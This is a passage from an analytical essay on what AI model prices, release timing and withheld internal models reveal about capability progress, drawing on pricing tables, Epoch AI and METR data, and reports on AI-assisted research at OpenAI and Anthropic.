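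| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 / $0.01 | $0.14 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 / $0.10 | $1.70 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 / $0.20 | $4.80 |
| 1 December | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, end of introductory price | $4 / $20 / $0.20 | $3.40 (was $1.70) |

The last column assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, which is often wrong. Opus 4.7 had the same rates as Opus 4.6 but cost 30 to 40 percent more per task, according to The Decoder. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model's advertised 40 percent saving over Opus 5 holds at the default effort setting, but that it costs more than Opus 5 at maximum effort.

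### Finding the cause

Six causes account for most price changes, and each tends to leave other traces.

| Cause | What an outsider would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| Lower serving cost | A stated saving about as large as the cut, and similar cuts on other models that use the same technique |
| Smaller model | A new model name, faster output and weaker recall of obscure facts, while the old model keeps its price |
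| Thinner margin | The same model at a price that has fallen much further than any stated saving |
| A rival's move | A cut soon after a rival's, to a similar price, on the products that compete most directly |
| Scarce computing power | A price rise, together with tighter usage limits, queues or slower output |
| End of a subsidy or introductory offer | A date for the rise, published in advance, and the same increase on every rate |

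Only the first two causes are evidence of technical progress, and a smaller model counts only if it can still do the larger one's work. A forecaster can start with the quickest check, looking at the developer's price page, which usually shows whether the old price was introductory. The forecaster can then check whether customers are still getting the same model. If they are, the forecaster can compare the price cut with the saving the developer reports, then look at rivals' prices and those of open-weight models with similar scores.

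Speed is a weaker clue than it used to be, because developers now sell it separately. OpenAI's fast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs the same model on chips from Cerebras, up to 14 times faster than the standard service. Any comparison of speeds before and after the price change therefore has to use the standard service for both.

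### OpenAI's 80 percent cut

GPT-5.6 Luna is the smallest of three models that OpenAI previewed in June. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the model's price to a fifth of its previous level. The cut applied to the existing model, so a switch to a smaller model can't explain it. A shortage of computing power can't explain it either, because a company short of capacity would hardly encourage more use by lowering its price.

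OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to efficiency. Sol, the largest of the three models, had rewritten some of the low-level code that runs them, which helped reduce serving costs by 20 percent. Sol's experiments also made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. If both gains applied fully to Luna and did not overlap, Luna's serving cost fell to about 0.8 / 1.15, or 70 percent of its earlier level. But its price fell to 20 percent of its earlier level. For the new price to cover the new cost, the old price must have been at least 3.5 times the old cost, a gross margin (the share of the price left after serving costs) of at least 71 percent.

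OpenAI also mentions better routing and context management without giving figures, so the true saving may be larger. If it isn't, OpenAI had either been charging far more than Luna cost to run or started selling it at a loss. The first is possible, since DeepSeek's theoretical profit of 545 percent of cost corresponds to a margin of about 85 percent.

The prices of the other two models suggest that Luna's cut was a response to competition. OpenAI cut the price of the mid-sized Terra by 20 percent and left Sol's unchanged, although Sol benefited from the same engineering. A shared saving doesn't explain why Luna's cut was so much larger, at 80 percent, but Luna had cheap open-weight rivals. DeepSeek had released V4 Flash in April at $0.14 for input, $0.28 for output and $0.0028 for cache reads, so the session above costs less than six cents on it. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna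 would have lost to another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from Chinese open-weight models, and notes that price cuts often come months after a launch, whereas this one came after three weeks.

The pressure open-weight models exert depends on how far they trail closed models. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI. At the index's usual 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take nearly seven months, but scores rise in jumps, so the two measures need not agree. By either measure, the developer of a frontier model has several months before anyone can offer an open-weight equivalent, while a small model like Luna may face open-weight competition from the day it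 is released.

There is also evidence against this explanation. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that only 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp, a corporate spending platform, use open-source or Chinese models. That figure counts American companies rather than tokens, so it could miss a few developers who buy cheap models in bulk. Still, it suggests that OpenAI was trying to keep customers who might leave, since few had already left.

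I would expect competition to explain most of Luna's cut.

Luna could do the same work on 31 July as on 29 July, so the price cut is not evidence that models had improved. For someone forecasting capability, the claim that Sol had rewritten OpenAI's serving code matters more than the price.

### Two launches on 22 September

Opus 5.5 is a better case for reading a lower price as progress. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model matches Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. Woolf quotes Anthropic's explanation for the lower price, which is that the model "requires less compute to serve". Outsiders can't check that directly, but they can check whether quality held up, and Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 5.5 first on its index, according to Digital Matters. More efficient models would be expected to produce this combination of falling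 prices and rising independent scores.

Anthropic probably set the exact price to match a rival's. GPT-5.6 Sol had cost the same $4 and $20 since 21 August. Other models also share prices. Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 all launched at $2 and $10, while Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 and $50. Three companies' serving costs are unlikely to match this closely. Lower costs may still have made Anthropic's cut possible.

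The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the two models 90 minutes after Opus 5.5. The short gap suggests that one company timed its launch around the other's, but it left OpenAI little time to work out a new price in response.

The advertised 50 percent cut also depends on the starting price. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) shows that OpenAI measured it from the earlier models' promotional price. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's launch price in June, GPT-6 Sol costs 60 percent less for input and 67 percent less for output.

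OpenAI credited better caching and serving, and reported higher benchmark scores. But Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) found only one independent measurement on launch day, and it showed no gain in capability for Sol and a decline for Luna. Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol a dud. A week later OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at the same headline price of $2 and $10, and Woolf found it comparable to Astra, the company's flagship. The price therefore did not reflect the difference Woolf saw between the two Sol models.

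### Introductory prices and subsidies

Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon on 1 December, from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20. The cache rate and the rates for slower and faster service doubled too. Faisal (2026) notes in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* that Google had labelled the launch rates as introductory on its price page and given the date of the increase. Since the rise was already scheduled, it was about equally likely whether or not AI was improving faster than before (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it gives forecasters little reason to change their forecasts.

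An outsider learns more when a company abandons such a plan. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 and planned to raise the price to $3 and $15 on 1 September. Anthropic (2026) recorded in a changelog that it had made the lower price permanent on 10 August. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had cut the prices of Luna and Terra, bringing Terra down to $2 and $12. Competition is the obvious explanation, though Anthropic may also have found the model cheaper to serve than it expected.

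Google's increases could reflect scarce computing power as well as a planned end to a discount. oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026), a Japanese log of price changes, lists a planned doubling of prices for two older Gemini Flash models on 1 January 2027, which also fits a shortage. But the log also shows that in November Google cut the price of video output from Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash by 30 percent and doubled its paid usage limits, which would be an odd decision if computing power were scarce in general.

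So far, the common prediction that AI prices will rise once investors stop paying for losses has done poorly for API prices. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* made this argument early in 2026, citing OpenAI's projected cash burn of $14 billion for the year and computing power that Microsoft reportedly supplies below market rates. Most API prices fell over the following months. A company can lose billions overall and still make money on each answer, because it also pays for research and for training new models. Axios put Anthropic's margin at about 40 percent in 2025, up from −94 percent the year before. A company with a 40 percent margin can cut prices by up to 40 percent before it sells below cost.

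On 29 October, OpenAI doubled the agent work included in its $100 and $500 monthly plans, according to oaoage. This effectively halved the price of that work for customers who used their full allowance.

### Premium tiers since 2024

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced a $200 monthly subscription that included o1 pro mode, a version of its o1 reasoning model that used more computing power on each answer. The following month, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that OpenAI was losing money on the plan because subscribers used it more than expected. The price was therefore not a reliable indicator even of what the service cost to provide.

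The API version, o1-pro, followed in March 2025 at $150 for input and $600 for output, ten times the price of ordinary o1. In June OpenAI released a successor, o3-pro, at $20 and $80. The price of OpenAI's best reasoning models thus fell by 87% in three months without a matching drop in capability, so these prices did not track capability.

Later Pro models also cost far more for a small gain in test scores. According to devtake, GPT-5.5 Pro cost $30 and $180, six times as much as GPT-5.5. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, it scored 1.1 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the ECI. The Pro versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 led their standard versions by 0.5 and 1.6 points. The average lead is about one month of progress at the usual rate and is smaller than the uncertainty in each score. A customer with a hard, valuable problem may still find the extra accuracy worth the price.

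In March 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI was planning agents at $2,000 a month for highly paid professionals, $10,000 for software development and $20,000 for PhD-level research. Some forecasters took this as a sign that the company expected to automate such jobs soon. OpenAI instead added its coding agent, Codex, to its $200 subscription in May 2025 and its $20 one in June. OpenAI's $500 plan, added in September, is the most expensive subscription among the 2026 changes that oaoage lists.

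The reported prices were not absurd estimates of what customers would spend. Roytburg reports that the top 1 percent of companies on Ramp spend about $7,200 per employee per month on AI. But they reached that sum mainly by buying a lot of ordinary service, not by subscribing to an artificial researcher. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September 2026 that she would like to charge business customers only for completed work, so the idea of selling results may return in another form. A leaked price plan shows what a company is considering, which is weaker evidence than a product with paying customers.

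### What the prices of Fable and Astra track

Capability alone doesn't explain why Fable 5 and Astra cost $10 and $50. Opus 5 nearly matched Fable 5 at half the price, and Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 on most work at 40 percent of its headline price. GPT-6.1 Sol came close to Astra at a fifth of its price, less than four weeks after Astra launched. These cheaper models came later, so a high price may still buy early access to a capability, but it doesn't show how large the advance is.

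Model size fits the prices better. Woolf describes Fable 5 as much larger than Opus 5, and Astra as similar in size to Fable 5.1. A larger model needs more computation for each token, so its developer has to charge more to earn the same margin. But neither company publishes the sizes of these models, and outsiders who estimate size partly from price can't then use that estimate to explain the price.

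Scarcity probably mattered in June, when Anthropic limited subscribers' access to Fable 5. It explains less by September, when Anthropic cut the cost of long sessions by more than half, which encouraged people to use the model more.

Customers' willingness to pay was limited. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reports that Fable 5 accounted for 8.0 percent of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic models in July, compared with 28.0 percent for Opus 4.8. Every Fable 5 rate was twice the corresponding Opus rate, so if customers used both models in the same way, they bought about one seventh as many Fable tokens as Opus tokens.

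Price may not fully explain Fable 5's low share, because companies are slow to change models even when the newer one is cheap. Sonnet 4.6 took 8.3 percent of July spending and its successor, Sonnet 5, took only 3.6 percent, although Sonnet 5 was on sale all month.

In Ramp's wider data, companies are moving towards cheaper models. The average price that American businesses paid per million tokens fell from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September, and frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53 to 45 percent in roughly a month. Such a shift lowers the average price even if no developer changes its prices. For example, if frontier models cost $1.10 per million tokens and others cost $0.30, that shift would lower the average by 9 percent.

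Roytburg also links a spike in Anthropic's average price to the launch of Fable 5 "in March", but Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Woolf's timeline also puts the release in June, and *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* says that Opus 4.8, which came out in late May, led a major ranking for about a week before Fable 5 overtook it. If the spike came in March, Fable 5 did not cause it.

In 1986, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed when a high price can be a credible sign of quality. Their theory applies to new products that buyers can't judge before they pay. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a good model costs a company $6 per job to run and a poor one costs $1. If the company charges $5 per job, buyers assume the model is poor and buy 100 jobs. If it charges $12, they assume the model is good and buy 35.

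| | Profit at $5 | Profit at $12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor model, costs $1 per job | $400 | $385 |
| Good model, costs $6 per job | −$100 | $210 |

The maker of the poor model earns more by charging $5 and the maker of the good model by charging $12, so buyers are right to treat the high price as a sign of quality. This works only if the good model costs more to serve. If both models cost $1 to serve, both makers would earn more at $5 and neither would charge $12.

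Milgrom and Roberts also allow for repeat purchases, which can make a low price, rather than a high one, a signal of quality. A company with a good product gains more from each first-time buyer because satisfied buyers come back, so it may start with a low price. Google's introductory offer on Gemini 4 is consistent with this, but also with an ordinary attempt to win customers from rivals.

AI models only partly meet the theory's conditions, because buyers can test a model before they spend much on it. If Anthropic's explanation is right, Opus 5.5 is also an exception to the link between quality and serving cost, because it is better than Opus 5 but needs less computation.

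## What the timing of releases shows

Release dates are public and easy to count, and they have come closer together since 2023. In June 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick (2026) argued that if AI can help improve itself, even in a very limited way, products and models should come out more often. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The mechanism is plausible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI does a growing share of the company's development work, and its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But a new model needs more than code. *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) quotes Matthew Barnett of MechanizeWork, who thinks data and computing power will hold the process back. It also quotes Mollick, who saw both sincere belief and "some marketing" in Anthropic's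 account.

### Two counts of releases

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested Mollick's claim the next day by counting the major models that five developers had released since early 2023.

| Developer | Releases since early 2023 | Releases in the latest four quarters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 |
| Google | 8 | 4 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 |

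Anthropic's yearly release rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled, while DeepSeek's was steady and Google's was flat until a burst in spring 2026. This is the pattern Mollick described, though SwiftAlerts notes that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often would also produce it.

The numbers are small enough that a rise from two releases one year to six the next could be due to chance. If the true rate never changed, and each of the eight releases was equally likely to fall in either year, six or more would fall in the second year about one time in seven.

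The zero for Meta is also doubtful. SwiftAlerts counts no frontier model from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025, but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026. In Epoch AI's data, Muse Spark was 6 points behind the best public model of its day. The better of the two Llama 4 models, which SwiftAlerts does count, was nearly 12 points behind.

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship releases from seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026, leaving out Muse Spark. The average gap between releases shrank from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. Segreto points out that much of this comes from more companies releasing models. Individual companies release far less often, though the gaps at some have also shrunk. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same years. Google's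 gap widened in 2026.

Mollick's contrast between two companies and the rest didn't last long. Meta released three more versions of Muse Spark between 9 July and early September. Google released four of its small Flash models in 106 days (Shao, 2026). Google said AI agents had helped refine the last of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and one of its researchers called the model "one giant leap for RSI".

Shao gives more ordinary reasons for the pace. Small models take less computing power to modify, so several teams can try changes at once, and demand for Google's models was growing while computing power was short. The gains were ordinary too. On the ECI, the third of the four models scored 2.7 points higher than the first, released 86 days earlier, a gain of slightly less than 1 point a month, compared with about 1.2 for the frontier as a whole. The second model scored no higher than the first.

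### How the count can rise without faster progress

Suppose a developer's best private model improves steadily by 14 ECI points a year, and each release is the newest version.

| | Two releases a year | Eight releases a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap between releases | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| Gain per release | 7 points | 1.75 points |
| Gain per month | 1.17 points | 1.17 points |
| Average distance of the public model behind the private one | 3.5 points | 0.9 points |

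The number of releases is four times as high in the second column, but the models improve at the same speed. The last row can mislead even someone who looks at scores. If the developer makes two releases in the first year and eight in the second, the average score of its public model rises by 16.6 points between the two years instead of 14, so progress seems to have sped up by 19 percent even though only the release schedule has changed.

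Something like this has happened at the frontier. The table divides the record-setting models in Epoch AI's data at the launch of GPT-5.

| Period | New records | Points gained | Gain per record | Gain per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 September 2024 to 7 August 2025 | 5 | 13.4 | 2.7 | 1.24 |
| 7 August 2025 to 9 June 2026 | 7 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 1.24 |

Records came about 50 percent more often in the second period, but each was a third smaller, so capability rose at the same pace.

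New names have a similar effect. Anthropic released Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 in just over six months, and Opus 4.8 scored 7.8 points higher than Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had skipped 4.6 and 4.7, customers would have ended up with the same model after half as many launches. Segreto thinks that the switch from rare flagships to frequent small updates explains part of the recent speed-up, and that companies can make that switch only once.

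How variants are counted matters even more. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, which Segreto counts as one release and Epoch AI as three. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, finds about 20 releases a month from major developers, while Segreto's 2026 figures work out to between three and four. Tunguz's count was flat from November 2025 to August 2026, while the best ECI score rose by about 12 points, roughly in line with the trend.

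Many releases are also attempts to catch up. Epoch AI's data include 19 models released between 8 April and 9 June 2026, when the best score rose by 3.9 points, and 20 released in the equally long period between 12 June and 13 August, when the best score didn't rise. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the number of developers with a model above 50 on its index rose from two to six in about six weeks that summer. Fable 5 stayed in first place throughout. The increase is important to anyone worried about how many companies can build a powerful model, but it isn't evidence that the best models were improving faster.

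### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tries to measure acceleration without distortion from the release schedule. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test. Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways.

| Preparation | What it guards against |
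| --- | --- |
| Only models that beat every earlier one | Releases that merely catch up |
| Only the main numbered models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Minor variants and new entrants |
| The best score so far, recorded for every day | Giving more weight to periods with many releases |
| A daily score on a straight line between one record and the next | Frequent releases that look like faster progress |

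In the example above, the last method removes the false acceleration. The average daily score rises by exactly 14 points between the two years, whether the developer makes two releases or eight.

Epoch AI then tested eight curves on each set of data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted them to the earlier data, checked how well they predicted later scores, mainly those from the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

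Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration under all four ways of preparing the data. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI's September update puts the rates at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest.

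The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training them for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in pace. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where training is easier because a computer can check answers. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

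The acceleration began in autumn 2024, before most of the increase in release counts. The best ECI scores stayed close to a straight line until June 2026, but several other curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI can't give a precise growth rate. If AI was speeding up its own development by then, the effect on public models was either small or only enough to offset research getting harder.

### What else sets a release date

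Competition can bring a launch forward. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) report in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 led Sam Altman to declare a "code red" at OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 just 23 days after Google's launch. That is too little time to train a frontier model from scratch, so OpenAI must already have done most of the work.

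A cluster of launches is weak evidence that companies are reacting to one another. Flagship releases come eight days apart on average, so even if their dates were random, there would be a better than even chance of four falling within eight days at least once a year.

Developers also have a financial reason not to delay a release. The AI policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a model earns back much of its training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. If a rival will catch up in 16 weeks regardless, a four-week delay shortens that period by a quarter. Events in the summer of 2026 support Ball's argument. A month after Fable 5 came out, GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below it on Artificial Analysis' index and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75. As more companies reach the frontier, this period gets shorter, which gives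 each of them a reason to release more often even if research is no faster.

Investors are another audience. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as heading for share offerings in 2026. Mollick singled out two of these companies, and both had a reason to appear to be making rapid progress that year, whether or not AI was helping to build their models. This general pressure can't explain why a model comes out in one week rather than another.

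An earnings date can sometimes explain the timing of a release. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, about three hours before its parent company's quarterly earnings call, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). The results included a negative free cash flow of about $9 billion. Even if Google chose the hour to please investors, the model was a real advance, scoring 9 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon on Artificial Analysis' index.

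Safety testing can delay a launch without making launches less frequent in the long run. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that the US government moved towards mandatory evaluation of frontier models in May. If every model had to wait six weeks for a test, and developers could work on the next one in the meantime, the rule would cause one unusually long gap when it began, and launches would then be as frequent as before. An outsider could easily mistake that gap for a slowdown.

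### Delays in the EU and the UK

Regulation has had a more visible effect on where models are released than on when they first appear. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a study by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the US. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

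GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law and its limits on training with personal data. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models only began to apply in August 2025 and weren't enforceable during the study.

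These attributions are tentative because they rest on public sources, and a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay. The comparison with the US also can't detect a rule or a safety test that delays a launch everywhere.

A delayed European release gives a forecaster almost no information about capability. Such delays have also rarely affected the best models. The UK never waited for the model that led the ECI, and the EU waited only once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, which European developers could already use through the API. GovAI found no delays among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026.

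### Early, late and cancelled releases

An outsider can call a release early or late only by comparing it with a date the developer gave or with the usual gap between the developer's releases. The next step is to measure how much the model improved over a long enough period. GPT-5.2 came 28 days after GPT-5.1 and scored 3.7 points higher, or 4 points a month. But GPT-5.1 had scored no higher than GPT-5, and measured from GPT-5, OpenAI's standard models had gained 3.3 points in four months, or 0.8 a month.

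A late release is much stronger evidence about that model than about the developer's next one. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026. It didn't, and Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded candidates because they didn't improve enough on Flash. On 7 August, Kan and colleagues wrote that Google had quietly cancelled the model. They also pointed to departing researchers and a change of leadership, and concluded that Google's odds of leading the field again "have dropped to zero".

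On 30 September, Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), scoring 23 points more than Google's previous model of that class. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google first, less than 12 weeks after Kan and colleagues' forecast. They were right that Gemini 3.5 Pro had gone badly, but they treated one failed model as proof of how its successors would do. Assigning a probability of zero was also a mistake, because under Bayes' rule no evidence, however strong, can raise it.

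Google then began to release models quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) describes Neon as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. Neon scored one point more than Carbon, though it was also faster and cheaper. The pace of Google's releases was therefore a poor guide to its progress, since its largest step followed a slow period and one of its smallest came during this fast one.

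What a cancelled release shows about capability trends depends mainly on the reason for it. If the model barely beats a smaller one, that suggests a technical problem, but a developer may also hold back a finished model because it considers the model too capable to release. One company's trouble is also weak evidence about the field. Simultaneous delays at several developers would be better evidence of a general slowdown, unless they shared another cause, such as a chip shortage or a new testing rule.

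### Capability gained per month

A better measure than the number of releases is

gain per month = (best score at the end − best score at the start) / number of months

Both scores have to come from the same version of the scale. Artificial Analysis' index, for example, scored Fable 5 at 64.9 in June 2026 and 60 in July. The dates also need a consistent rule, because many models now reach selected users first. Testers had Argon by 30 September, but paying customers did not get it until about mid-October.

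Scores should be compared over about a year. Recent ECI scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the difference between two of them is uncertain by about 4 points if the errors are independent. That is small compared with the usual gain of 14 points in a year, but larger than the 3.5 points expected in three months. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier as a whole reaches 168.8 on 3 December 2026. A new record on that date would have to exceed 175 to fall above the 90 percent prediction interval.

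The same measure gives a fairer test of Mollick's claim. The table uses each developer's best ECI score on 10 June of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

| Developer | Gain per month, year to June 2025 | Gain per month, year to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Google | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Meta | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Mollick was right that Anthropic and OpenAI were pulling away from Google and DeepSeek. But Anthropic's rate of improvement rose by less than the uncertainty in the scores, and OpenAI's fell. Meta, which had no releases that year by SwiftAlerts' count, improved as fast as Anthropic. The one-off jump from reasoning models raised the first year's rates, so these figures could miss a modest acceleration at Anthropic or OpenAI.

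## What withheld and restricted models show about capability and risk

Most of the models counted and scored so far were available to outsiders. These products understate what developers can do, because developers usually have better models internally. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Some models then go only to selected customers, as Mythos Preview did in April 2026, and others are never sold.

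### From a lead in time to a gap in capability

The internal lead is the time by which a developer's best private model is ahead of its best public one. To convert it into a difference in capability, a forecaster needs a measure that grows exponentially, such as METR's time horizon. Then

hidden gap = 2^(internal lead / doubling time)

If the best private model is three months ahead of the best public one, and time horizons double every four months, the private model's horizon is 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as long. If the public model had a horizon of ten hours, the private one would have a horizon of about 17. At the ECI's usual pace, the same lead is about 3.5 points, only slightly more than the uncertainty in a single score.

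If private models stay three months ahead of public ones, public models show the same trend three months later. A changing lead distorts the trend. If the lead grows from two months to five over a year, public models make only nine months' worth of progress in twelve, so they seem to improve a quarter more slowly than the private ones.

How much a month's lead matters also depends on how fast models are improving. If the time horizon of private models doubles every two months, a three-month lead means a time horizon 2.8 times as long, instead of 1.7 times. *How useful is the information you get*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, similarly argues that company insiders' two months of extra information could matter far more during very rapid progress.

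### How large the lead has been

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the April announcement, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. The public got a comparable model on 9 June, so staff had a lead of at least nearly three months. The known lead for OpenAI's Astra is shorter, at about six weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows training experiments with Astra-class models from 20 July, and Astra launched on 3 September, though earlier versions may have existed.

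METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models. An automated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, says that METR found none of them significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May. The companies' private models of mid-March were thus no more than about two months ahead of what developers had described in public. But the documented models included Mythos Preview, which was not on sale.

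Three months is therefore a reasonable starting guess for the internal lead, but the lead for a particular model could easily be half or twice that.

Mathematics lets outsiders check what a private model can do, because they can verify a proof without access to the model that found it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the result, according to The Decoder. On 30 November Anthropic published an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Two days later Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, found by a team of agents using an internal version of Gemini 4.

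These results show a minimum level of private capability. To estimate how long private models have been ahead of public ones, a forecaster would also need to know when a public model could first have done the same. Gemini 4 was already on sale when DeepMind posted its proof, so the team of agents and the mathematician who guided them may have mattered more than any difference between the internal and public versions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, who puts the computing power that companies use with their own models at something like 10,000 times what ordinary users have. The figure is rough, but it means a company would keep part of its advantage even if it released every model immediately.

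### Coding agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of coding-agent work a day, valued at API prices, and the 90th percentile user more than $7,000. Agents across the organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June.

Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that this growth was occurring among the company's researchers. It can't continue for long, because another year of it would bring the median researcher's use to about $2.5 million a day.

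Part of the growth may come from a more expensive model. Willison noticed that median spending stayed around $150 to $165 a day into July, then climbed to about $600. He guessed that staff had gained access to Astra before its release. If OpenAI valued internal use at Astra's later list price, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol would almost double the bill for the same tokens. The rest of the nearly fourfold rise would come from using more tokens. The guess may be wrong, since from 7 August OpenAI allowed Astra to run only in higher-security research environments.

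Greater use doesn't necessarily mean greater capability. OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown, and staff may have learned to run more agents at once. The share of tasks that agents finish without help is a better measure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that this share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Both gains are large, but much smaller than the growth in spending. Success also depended on the kind of work, ranging from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

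### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether private progress has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

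Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The table combines figures from Brinsa, Mowshowitz and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
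| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Earlier estimate, before the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Paces that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 to 3 |

The interval for the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the other analyses fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later change in pace look bigger than it was.

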